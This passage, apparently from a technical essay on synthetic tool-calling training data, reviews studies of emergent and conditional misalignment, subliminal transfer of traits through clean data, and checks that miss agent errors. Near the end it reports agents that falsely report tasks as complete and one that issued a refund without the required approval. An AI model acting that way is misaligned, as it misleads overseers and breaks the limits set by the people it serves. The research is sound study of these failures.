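These methods still depend on the stronger model's judgement, but at a different point. In Lyu and colleagues' method, an occasional slip by the teacher does little harm, because a bad correction usually leads to a wrong answer and the method discards the attempt. It is more dangerous if the teacher misreads a schema. If it treats the drone's `distance` as feet, it will mark a student's correct conversion to metres as the mistake and replace it. Checking the final result would catch this only if the check measures how far the drone flew.

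## Whether a few bad examples can change behaviour outside the task

The third premise, that a few scattered errors barely affect the student, assumes that the harm is roughly proportional to the share of bad records and that a wrong call to the drone's lights affects only calls to those lights. In 2025, researchers found that training on wrong answers in a narrow area can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations, and that a model can pick up traits from records with no errors in them. Both effects are real, but the conditions that produce them are uncommon in tool-call data.

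### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same effect with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and when they asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

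Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that is strongest on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. They suggest that training on bad answers amplifies this "toxic persona" because the persona makes those answers more probable, and that the amplified persona then affects other conversations.

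Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's whole persona changes. In their experiments, a model behaved worse on prompts that were closer to its training data, with distance measured using the model's internal activity before training. The average correlation between distance and bad behaviour was −0.73.

On either account, good records should help. If 99% of the records are good, a general shift towards bad answers raises the loss on far more records than it lowers. But if the bad records share a feature, the student can reduce its loss by behaving badly only where that feature appears.

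### How much bad data it takes

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* tests the proportion directly. It fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 records at a time about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of them wrong. Outside code, separate runs used obvious and subtle errors. A judge model then rated the answers to questions unrelated to the training data. These are the shares it rated "evil":

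| Incorrect records | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Code, obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 90% | 22.5% | 38.9% | 0% |

According to the paper's conclusion, both performance and alignment can deteriorate by an order of magnitude once more than 10% to 25% of the data is incorrect. The table and the abstract both contradict this for alignment. The errors may not have caused the drop in task performance at 10%, since the paper has no model fine-tuned only on correct records for comparison.

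Wang and colleagues found a lower threshold in one domain. With the total again fixed at 6,000 records, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic-persona pattern was already more active at 5% bad data, when the behavioural tests still detected no misalignment.

*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying results at low proportions of bad data. Hu, Wang and colleagues mixed wrong medical answers into an ordinary instruction-following dataset, then tested whether the student would contradict its own beliefs under pressure, for example to sell a product it had reason to think was harmful. With 1% wrong answers, the honesty score was 25% lower than before training for Qwen2.5-7B and 8% lower for Llama-3.1-8B. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026)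 also reports substantial dishonesty at 1% to 5%, but Hu contributed to an earlier edition of that report, so the two may describe the same experiments.

A second test measured deception and gave weaker results. Qwen's deception rate was 18.9% (34 of 180 questions) after training on clean data and 22.8% (41 of 180) with 2% wrong answers. Llama's rate was lower with 5% wrong answers than with none, and rose clearly only at 30%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The drop in Qwen's honesty is harder to dismiss, and it is the best evidence that 1% of bad records can affect behaviour outside their own subject. However, those records were medical misinformation, which is very different from a mistyped argument in a tool call.

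Good records can also hide misalignment without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

They found the same with insecure code mixed into ordinary chat. On standard questions, GPT-4o's misalignment stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the records were insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data, misalignment reached 22.3% with only 20% insecure code. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5% of the records, the lowest share they highlight.

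Every tool-calling request uses the student's training format, so a cue of this kind would always be present. In ordinary conversation, the structured format probably reduces misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues put the same bad content into two formats, and misalignment on general questions was 52.5% lower on average when the content was written as code than as advice.

Small students may also be less susceptible, at least to bad code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models entirely on insecure code. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. The misalignment appeared late in training, and in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

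Small model size offers less protection against bad advice. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, misaligned every model they tried, including some with only one to three billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, about 300 pieces of bad career advice did as much damage as 5,900, while 59 did little in a single pass. A file of 50,000 records with 1% wrong contains 500 wrong records, more than the 300 in that experiment, but they are mixed with 49,500 good records, and the experiment's 300 were not mixed with any.

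The percentages in these studies are hard to compare. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the eight questions featured in the original study gave a rate of 20%, while its 48 pre-registered questions gave 6%. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data.

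### Accidental slips and harmful answers

Most of the wrong records in these experiments were wrong on purpose, because someone had instructed a model to give bad advice or to write insecure code without a warning. If a generator searches for buses on the 21st when the user is leaving on the 12th, it has made a mistake that a malicious character would be no more likely to make than a helpful one.

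The apparent motive seems to matter. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. These models showed no broad misalignment on standard tests. When the test questions had a similar educational framing, Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers but only 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

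Training on wrong answers can still cause misaligned behaviour when the content is harmless. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. After training on the mildest errors in mathematics, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned. After training on the worst, which were close to nonsense, over 60% were. In all four subjects, the less the model had believed the answers before training, the worse it behaved afterwards.

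A generator's mistakes are usually plausible, so they belong at the mild end of that scale. Strange but harmless training data can also produce a rate of about 4%. *Position* (2026) measured 4.5% and 5.9% on two such datasets, using different models. Plausible mistakes may not be milder when the content is harmful, since Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice.

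The tool-call error most like the bad examples in these experiments is confirming a booking without calling `BookBus`. The record shows that the confirmation is false, and it would mislead a real user. If the generator often made this error, the student might learn to be dishonest in other tasks too, although nobody seems to have tested this.

In the closest test of accidental errors, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable functions that people had written for real software and, separately, on people's poor answers to mathematics questions. Some of the models became incoherent and gave answers that the judge marked as misaligned. Among models that stayed coherent, the rate of misaligned answers was below 1%, even though every training example was flawed. The toxic-persona pattern was also not very active.

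People who deliberately plant bad records can change a model's behaviour with only a few of them, because they can design every record to push the model in the same direction. Scattered accidental errors have no common direction, so they tend to cancel out. A systematic error repeats one behaviour, and the student may well learn it. But if that behaviour is treating feet as metres, there is little reason for it to spread beyond measurements.

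### Traits carried by records without errors

Correcting every label would not stop the student from picking up the generator's other traits. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't in a strict number format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially.

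Misalignment can spread in the same way. In another experiment, a misaligned model wrote reasoning for mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no bad intent. The student trained on this reasoning still became misaligned. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version published in *Nature*, reports the same effect with code.

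The effect depended on a shared base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this, and for a squared-error loss the idea is short. Suppose the student starts with parameters θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on some input respond to small changes in the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about *J*Δ, and one training step of size η moves the student by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

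$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. A student with different starting parameters from the teacher has a different *J*, so the guarantee no longer holds.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much it matters that the teacher and student share a base model. They trained small teacher models to favour an animal, then trained student models on numbers the teachers generated and control students on numbers from an unbiased model. They then compared how probable the animal was in each student's answers about preferences.

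| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

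The first four rows are for Pythia, a family of open models. Even the lower rows contain more successes than chance would produce, so the effect doesn't require a shared base, but it is usually tiny without one. A few pairs of different models showed large gains, often after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), an instruction to love owls acts like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity. The vector also shifts which numbers the model chooses, in a way specific to that model. A student that learns to match the numbers acquires a similar vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also points to quirks of the individual model. Adding random noise to the teacher's and student's parameters made the transfer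 2.7 times as strong in Gemma and 1.8 times as strong in Llama.

Tang and colleagues found that part of the effect in Pythia came from a simpler signal, which was how often the teacher used each number. Random sequences that matched only those frequencies produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappears when training updates all the parameters, but Tang and colleagues observed it in that case too. The dispute makes little difference to the many developers who train tool-calling students with LoRA.

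A student model could therefore inherit an unwanted trait even if a reviewer approved every label in the file. The generator must have the trait, and the two models must usually share a base. A developer who uses Claude or GPT to train a small Qwen or Llama model is working with two different bases. Even large and small models from the same family normally start from different parameters. The risk is greater when a model learns from its own earlier outputs or from a fine-tuned copy of itself.

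Preferences can sometimes pass between models from different families. Tang and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which this happened through filtered ordinary text, which can carry more meaning than numbers. Transfer is also easier when the student writes the text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, as in some forms of on-policy training. With that method, a preference for bears spread in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Some of this signal was not well hidden, because the teacher gave extra probability to animal names even when the text contained none. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss for one pair of models of different sizes, the transfer almost disappeared.

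## What the generator leaves out

The fourth premise is that the records cover the requests the student will receive in use. A file can fail to do this even if every label is correct, and a reviewer can miss the gap because they can only judge records that exist. If no drone record has a user asking for something the drone can't do, the student will probably make a tool call whatever the user says.

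### What a gap costs

Divide the requests that users make into slices, which are subsets that share a feature. Let $\pi_s$ be the share of real requests that fall in slice *s*, and $e_s$ the student's error rate on that slice. The student's error rate in use is

$$E = \sum_s \pi_s\, e_s$$

Suppose the student is wrong on 30% of requests that need no tool call and on 2% of all others. If 1% of requests need no call, its total error rate is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.3%. If 20% need no call, the same student's total is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%, or 7.6%. A developer who tests on the first mix will measure 2.3% and may then release the student to users who send the second.

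The formula also helps a developer decide what to fix. In the second case, even if wrong labels caused every error on the other requests, correcting every label would lower the total by only 1.6 points, while teaching the student when not to call a tool could lower it by up to 6.

### How requests go missing

Generated files tend to be short of:

- requests that need no tool, such as "What can you do?"
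- requests with missing or contradictory details, such as a return trip dated before the outward one
- tool failures, such as a timetable service that times out
- rare tools and rare argument values
- the wording of real users, who make typos, trail off and seldom know what a tool is called.

Some of these gaps arise because the generator tends to repeat the same values. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* describes a test in which a model was repeatedly asked to fill in one argument of a call, at a temperature of 1.0. In samples of 20 answers each, the model gave `USD` as the currency 16 times, `john_doe` as the TikTok username 16 times and some form of New York as the city 11 times. Published data is more varied but still lopsided. In a random sample of 20 currency values from ToolACE, 10 were `USD`.

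A student model that only has to copy a value from the request may handle currencies it has never seen. The risk is greater when it has to supply the value from memory. The paper's example is stock tickers, where a model may correctly give `AAPL` for Apple but get a smaller company's ticker wrong.

Other gaps come from designing the tools first and then deriving user requests from them. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline, SynthAPI. A model invents an app, lists everything a person can do in it, writes the code, and then writes tasks based on items from the list. Every request therefore has a tool that can fulfil it. The prompt also requires the model to name the app in every task and to write commands, not questions. The finished tasks contain no ambiguity, and there is no simulated user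 whom the student could ask for a missing detail, which Szot and colleagues list as a limitation. The tools are also deterministic, so a service never goes down and then recovers.

Model-written tools are biased toward reading information rather than changing it. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities via Grounded Interaction Synthesis* (2026) sorted the tools in several datasets by function and found that more than 75% of them only read information, with the share above 90% in some datasets. A mistake usually does more harm when a tool changes something. The bias is avoidable, since about 60% of SynthAPI's 10,472 functions change data.

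Measures that prevent wrong labels can also create gaps in the training data. The pipeline in *Linguistic and Argument Diversity* takes earlier arguments into account when choosing each new one, so that an end time doesn't come before its start time. It also removes any alternative tool that could plausibly answer the request. But real users mix up dates, and Hathidara and colleagues found that company software contains near-duplicate tools.

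The most common filter keeps only the tasks that the generator solved. Szot and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 up to four attempts at each task, kept the first success and discarded the task if all four failed. If the generator succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, a task survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^4$$

A task with *p* = 0.9 almost always survives, while one with *p* = 0.1 survives 34% of the time. If a tenth of the original tasks are of the harder kind, they make up 3.7% of the filtered file. A stricter filter therefore supports the first premise, that the labels are right, but weakens the fourth.

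### Does variety help the student?

*Linguistic and Argument Diversity* provides the strongest evidence on wording and argument values. Its pipeline writes the call first. For each argument, the model proposes several values, and the program picks the one that adds the most variety among similar arguments across the file. The model then writes up to 25 requests for the call, in five rounds. A judge model rejects requests that don't fit the call, and the program keeps the one that adds the most variety in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. In one set, the requests for a Melbourne software engineer's salary range from a ten-word question to a 42-word message from a city planner.

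The researchers generated 1,793 records in this way and drew samples of the same size from ToolACE and APIGen. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on each set, then tested the resulting models on 1,240 single-turn requests from BFCL, the public tool-calling test that Yuan and colleagues also used. For 240 of those requests, none of the available tools is relevant, so the right answer is to make no call.

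| Correct answers on BFCL | New dataset | ToolACE | APIGen | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 requests that need a call | 83.4% | 73.6% | 72.2% | 47.2% |
| 240 requests that need no call | 92.9% | 95.4% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| All requests | 85.2% | 77.8% | 77.1% | 38.3% |

The student trained on the more varied data scored about seven points higher overall than either of the others. Variety may not explain the whole gain, because the datasets also cover different tools and the new one has more tempting wrong tools in each record. The comparison is also weak evidence about files of 50,000 records, where ordinary generation might produce more of the rare cases by chance.

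The same student did worst of the three on requests that need no call. It made 17 wrong calls in 240, compared with 11 for the student trained on ToolACE and 6 for the one trained on APIGen. The gap between 17 and 11 could easily be chance, but the gap between 17 and 6 is less likely to be.

The student trained on the new data is wrong on 16.6% of requests that need a call and 7.1% of those that don't, while the student trained on APIGen is wrong on 27.8% and 2.5%. By the slice formula, the first student has the lower total error rate unless more than about 71% of requests need no call. A tool built for a single job will rarely get such a mix, but a general chat assistant that only occasionally needs a tool might. If 90% of its requests need no call, the first student is wrong 8.0% of the time and the second 5.0%.

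The high no-call scores on BFCL also depend on the kind of request. When the researchers tested each student on the two datasets it hadn't trained on, with a judge model grading the answers, accuracy on no-call requests was between 28.5% and 69.4%. This is probably partly because some of those requests are harder. For instance, the new dataset includes requests that would justify a call if the user hadn't left out a required detail. An error rate of 30% on no-call requests is therefore plausible, and "no call needed" is too broad to treat as a single slice.

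### More tasks or more tools

Szot and colleagues measured the value of different kinds of variety on a much larger scale. They generated 458,752 tasks across 64 apps and trained 849 student models, with 2, 4, 9 or 27 billion parameters, on different selections. They varied four things:

- *A*, the number of apps, each with its own tools
- *T*, the number of task instructions per app
- *S*, the number of different starting databases for each instruction
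- *D*, the amount of data in each database, most of it irrelevant to the task when *D* is high.

The number of training tasks is *A* × *T* × *S*. For the 9-billion-parameter student, the best way to allocate a fixed number of tasks depended on how many there were. With 64 to 512 tasks, concentrating on 8 apps worked best. With 4,096 or more, using all 64 apps was clearly best. Repeating instructions with different databases also helped only in larger files. Two databases per instruction worked best between 512 and 4,096 tasks, and four worked best above that. Extra irrelevant data also helped most in large files.

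The small-file result matters for developers with modest budgets. If a model has to learn both the basic skill and every exception from a few hundred records, spreading them over as many tools as possible may leave too few examples of anything.

Szot and colleagues summarise the results in a formula for the student's score, on a scale where 0 is the student before training and 1 is the best result they observed:

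$$\hat P = \sigma\big(c_0 + c_A \log_2(A\,S\,D)\big)\;\sigma\big(b_0 + b_T \log_2 T\big)^{\nu}$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises from 0 to 1, and the other constants are fitted to the data. The first factor is a ceiling that depends on the variety of apps and databases. The second is how close the student gets to that ceiling, and this closeness depends on the number of instructions per app.

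For the 9-billion-parameter student and a file with 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database for each and *D* = 2, the predicted score is 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.76. These figures use the published constants ($c_0$ = −0.25, $c_A$ = 0.236, $b_0$ = −0.41, $b_T$ = 0.495 and ν = 1.46). Because the score is already close to the ceiling, doubling the instructions per app would raise the prediction by less than 0.01. Doubling the number of apps instead, which produces the same number of tasks, would raise it to 0.79.

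To test the formula, Szot and colleagues held back the quarter of training runs that used the most computing power. On those runs, its predictions were off by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.17 for a formula that uses only the number of tasks.

They also compared the file just described with a second one. Each had 32,768 tasks. The second had 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and *D* = 4. The table gives success rates on three outside tests: the harder part of AppWorld, which has everyday tasks in simulated apps; the multi-turn part of BFCL; and ASTRA-Bench, which has tasks for a personal assistant.

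| Success rate, more instructions → more variety | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 38.4% → 45.0% | 53.0% → 56.2% | 73.8% → 74.1% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 44.9% → 48.8% | 47.5% → 49.9% | 59.6% → 61.5% |
| ASTRA-Bench | 71.1% → 72.3% | 74.2% → 75.5% | 77.3% → 79.3% |

The more varied file did better in all nine comparisons, but some of the differences are tiny, and the comparisons come from only three pairs of students. On ASTRA-Bench, both files made the largest student slightly worse than the 80.2% it scored before training.

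Training on a large dataset with the wrong contents can make a model worse. Szot and colleagues trained the two smaller students on Nemotron-Agentic, an NVIDIA collection of about 335,000 trajectories in which a model simulates the tools. In five of eight comparisons, the students performed worse than before training. The researchers blame the collection's short, simple tasks, though they didn't check whether wrong labels contributed.

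Two other sources support the preference for more tools. Szot and colleagues sampled an existing dataset from another pipeline and found the same pattern: fewer apps worked better up to 512 tasks, and more apps worked better at 1,024. *ToolVerse* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning, reports that adding training environments generally improved results on outside tests. Neither result shows that this variety fills every gap, and none of SynthAPI's tasks teaches a student to ask the user a question, however many apps it has.

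### Writing tasks from the student's failures

A developer who doesn't know what is missing can train a student, see where it fails and generate more records for those cases. Esakkiraja's *AutoSynthData* (2026) presents a system for doing this at ServiceNow, a business software company. A machine-written summary, SnipVote's *ServiceNow CoreAI builds AutoSynthData to turn agent failures into training tasks* (2026), describes the inputs as the agent's failures and a stronger model's successful trajectories. The system turns these into new tasks for the same software environment, each with a program that checks the result. *SENTINEL* (2026) applies a similar idea during reinforcement learning. It uses rules it finds in company policy documents to write tasks that target the current model's weaknesses.

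Researchers at Renmin University of China have measured gains from AutoMaster, a system that uses a related method. According to 智东西's *人大高瓴开源AutoMaster* (2026), a Chinese news report, they found that successful trajectories often contain unfounded assumptions and superficial checks, while careful checking and troubleshooting are rare. AutoMaster compares the stronger model's trajectories with the student's, and in later rounds also studies the trained student's mistakes. It then writes instructions that make the stronger model demonstrate the missing habits, even on tasks that model could already solve.

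The researchers compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on successful trajectories. Both methods used the same stronger model, the same pool of tasks and 512 trajectories each. Across two student models and three kinds of task (command-line work, web search and software engineering), AutoMaster's students scored 1.42 to 8.99 points higher on average. These gains are somewhat inflated if the mistakes AutoMaster analyzed came from the same tests that produced the final scores.

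All of these methods need failures to learn from. If the same generator writes both the training data and the requests used to find failures, the requests will probably have the same gaps as the data. Requiring a successful trajectory from the stronger model also excludes tasks that model can't do. These methods are most useful when the failures come from real users.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues showed that when each generation of a model trains on the previous one's output, rare content disappears first, and the output eventually becomes narrow and distorted compared with the original data. They called this model collapse.

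Rare content can be lost by chance. If a kind of request makes up a share *p* of a model's output, a sample of *n* records contains none of it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 1,000, that is 37%. A model trained only on such a sample may never produce that kind of request, and each later generation trained the same way may lose others.

Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, studied shorter chains of one to three rounds. They replaced part of a human-written training set with unfiltered examples that the model itself had written. Performance stayed within 3% of the original with up to 20% generated data and fell by 8% to 15% beyond 30%.

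These limits don't apply to a typical tool-call file, which a stronger model writes and a filter checks. Szot and colleagues trained their students only on generated trajectories, and the 9-billion-parameter student rose from 26.4% to 77.0% on AppWorld with the full dataset. The losses also don't build up in a single round of fine-tuning. If the file lacks some kind of request, the generator can still produce it, and the developer can ask for more. The losses would build up if the developer used each student as the generator for the next one.

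### Measuring coverage

The most direct check is to compare each slice's share of the training file with its share of real use. If 20% of logged requests need no call but only 1% of the training records contain such a request, the developer has found a gap. The shares don't have to match, since a rare but important slice may need more records than its share of use suggests. The developer should look for slices that are scarce in the file but are common in use or where errors do serious harm. Logs can also miss some of what users need, because users stop asking for things that never work.

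Even without logs, a developer can count how many records use each tool, each optional argument and each combination of tools. The total number of records is a weak measure of coverage on its own. SynthAPI's tasks used a median of only 51% of an app's tools, even with 1,024 tasks per app. *AgentMercury* (2026), which generated 43,300 tasks for business software, found that the tasks differed mainly in the tools they offered and much less in their wording. A random 7.4% of the tasks kept much of the variety in tools.

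For argument values, *Linguistic and Argument Diversity* groups similar values together and calculates the entropy of the groups,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of values in group *i*. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to interpret, since it is the number of equally common groups that would give the same entropy. The sample of 20 currencies from ToolACE has an entropy of 2.46, equivalent to about 5.5 equally common currencies. The model that mostly answered `USD` scores 1.02, equivalent to two, and the new dataset scores the maximum of 4.32, equivalent to 20.

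A maximum entropy score doesn't make the values realistic. The new dataset also got the maximum for TikTok usernames, but 18 of the 20 in its sample end in an underscore and a year, such as `CamperCindy_2045`. All 20 are different, so the entropy doesn't reflect the pattern. A student trained on them might have trouble with a username that contains full stops or isn't in English.

Such patterns are easier to notice when the generated requests are compared with requests from people. A developer can describe the product to people who haven't seen the schemas or the generated data, ask them to write what they would say to it, and group their requests by kind. The share of requests that belong to kinds missing from the file is a direct estimate of how much the generator leaves out, at least for users like them.

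The same requests also give a rough idea of what nobody has thought of yet. By an estimate that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, the chance that the next request will be of a new kind is about

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of requests collected and $f_1$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If 200 requests include 12 kinds that occur only once, about 6% of future requests will be of kinds that the collection doesn't contain. The answer depends on how finely the developer divides the kinds, so the division should be fine enough to separate requests that call for different behaviour, such as a missing date and a date that has already passed.

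## What automatic checks catch and miss

Most developers run automatic checks on the generator's records and train only on those that pass. Someone defending the first premise, that the generator is seldom wrong, can therefore make the weaker claim that few wrong records pass the checks. This is usually true of malformed calls, but wrong argument values pass much more often. If the generator misreads a schema and the checking model misreads it in the same way, the resulting error can pass almost every check.

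### The three stages of APIGen

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *APIGen*, describe the pipeline behind the xLAM-60K dataset, which several later projects reuse. Each record has to pass three checks in turn:

1. A program discards output that it can't parse, and calls with a function or argument that isn't in the schemas.
2. The pipeline runs each remaining call on the real service and discards it if it fails, for instance because of a wrong type or a timeout.
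3. A judge model reads the request, the available functions and the results, and decides whether the calls do what the user asked.

Liu and colleagues aimed for 40,000 records from each of four open models. The table gives the share that each stage rejected.

| Generator | Format | Execution | Judge | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 2.0% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 84.1% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.2% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 66.0% |
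| Mixtral-8x7B | 8.3% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 38.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 10.8% | 38.7% | 16.1% | 34.4% |

(The published counts for Mixtral-8x7B are 1,000 short of 40,000.)

The two stronger generators failed the first two checks much less often. Current models would probably fail them even less often, since only about one call in a thousand broke a tool's schema in the coding runs that Shan and colleagues examined. But among calls that ran without an error, the judge rejected 6% of DeepSeek-V2-Chat's and 21% of Mixtral-8x22B's.

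The public dataset consists of the records from these two generators that passed all three stages. Annotators later read 100 of them for *Linguistic and Argument Diversity* and failed them in about a fifth of their judgements. Some of those failures were for vague or incoherent requests, which APIGen's judge wasn't mainly looking for, but the three checks clearly left errors in the dataset.

The pipeline also adds every accepted record to the pool of examples it later shows the generator. The generator can then copy a mistake that passes all three checks into new records, which is one way a single error can become systematic.

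### What each check can see

A schema check compares a call only with the schema, not with the user's request, so if the user wants a bus on the 12th, a search for flights on the 21st passes. Running the call catches some further errors, because a real tool will reject a booking reference that doesn't exist, but the flight search still runs without an error. A stronger check compares the records in the tool's database after the run with those a correct run would leave. The table shows which of the ten kinds of error each check can catch.

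| Kind of error | Schema check | Running the call | Comparing final records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | Yes | Yes | If it changes the outcome |
| Wrong tool | If the tool doesn't exist | If the call fails | If it changes the outcome |
| Missing or invented argument | If a required argument is missing | If the tool rejects the call | If it changes the outcome |
| Wrong value | If the type or range is wrong | If the tool rejects the value | If it changes the outcome |
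| Call where none was needed | No | No | If the call changes records |
| No call where one was needed | No | No | If the call would have changed records |
| Wrong order | No | If a later call depends on an earlier one | If it changes the outcome |
| Request that does not match its call | No | No | If the expected records are based on the request |
| Invented tool result | No | No | If the model acts on it |
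| Answer that the results do not support | No | No | No |

Checking calls by running them also limits which tools the data can include. Liu and colleagues started with the 16,464 web services in ToolBench and kept 3,539, after removing those that didn't respond, had unusable documentation or took no arguments. If a service is briefly down, the pipeline will also reject a correct call to it.

### When a language model plays the tool

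Running a call reveals less when there is no real tool behind it. In many pipelines, a language model reads the schema and the call and makes up a result. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye et al., 2025) generated tens of thousands of tools that are only simulated this way and measured how well the simulation works.

The simulator was given valid calls and deliberately faulty ones. Of 200 responses checked by hand, 94% were correct. A program checked the responses to another 498 calls with known answers, and 98% were correct. The simulator also imitated 20 tools from an existing benchmark and matched the real tool's response in 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most of the mismatches came from details such as whether a tool checks the user's login or the arguments first.

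Errors at this rate add up over a long task. If each response is independently correct with probability 0.94, every response is correct in 73% of 5-call trajectories and 29% of 20-call trajectories. At 0.98, the figures are 90% and 67%. Accuracy on ordinary calls is probably closer to 0.98, since many of the 200 hand-checked calls were designed to fail.

For training data, the worst case is a simulator that accepts a call the real tool would reject. In one example, a call for figures had a start date of 31 January and an end date of 1 January, and the simulated tool returned data anyway. The generator then gets no error message, and the bad call passes the execution check.

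A second model caught that case. It audits each tool by reading the simulator's responses to test calls, and Castellani and colleagues report that it identifies incorrect behaviour with 97% accuracy. Filtering reduced the collection from 85,447 tools to 73,883. The audit removes tools that are hard to simulate, but it doesn't check the responses the remaining tools give later, while the generator writes records.

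### Comparing the final records

Microsoft built its ThinkingBox test environment around comparing final records. *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the booking's `special_requests` field is still empty.

ThinkingBox starts every run with its own copy of the same database, and a language model plays the user. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the expected one. The order of the calls normally doesn't matter, so an agent may read the support ticket and the booking in either order. Some required actions, such as telling the traveller that a quiet room isn't guaranteed, don't change the database. For those, a judge model answers a narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's reply. *One Success Isn't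 Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30 of the 507 tasks need such a question.

Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* compares this check with weaker ones on 121,680 runs by 12 models. Of these, 79,853 failed. About two thirds of the failed runs (67%) looked complete. The agent had called a tool that changes records, the last tool result contained no explicit error, and the closing message indicated that the work was done. But in 99% of all failed runs, the database was wrong:

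- In 78%, a field had the wrong value.
- In 43%, the agent had made a change that nobody asked for.
- In 25%, a required change was missing.

A developer who kept every run that looked complete would therefore have kept about 53,700 failures. There were 41,827 successful runs, so at least 56% of the kept runs would have been failures. The share of failures should be much lower in most training files, because these tasks are difficult and some of the models are weak. Still, the result shows that a clean transcript is weak evidence that the task was done.

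Some of these failures look like good service. A traveller asked to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy allows this only with a manager's approval, but in 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room, refunded the difference and closed the ticket without that approval. Every call was valid and did what the user wanted, so only a check that takes the policy into account can reject such a run.

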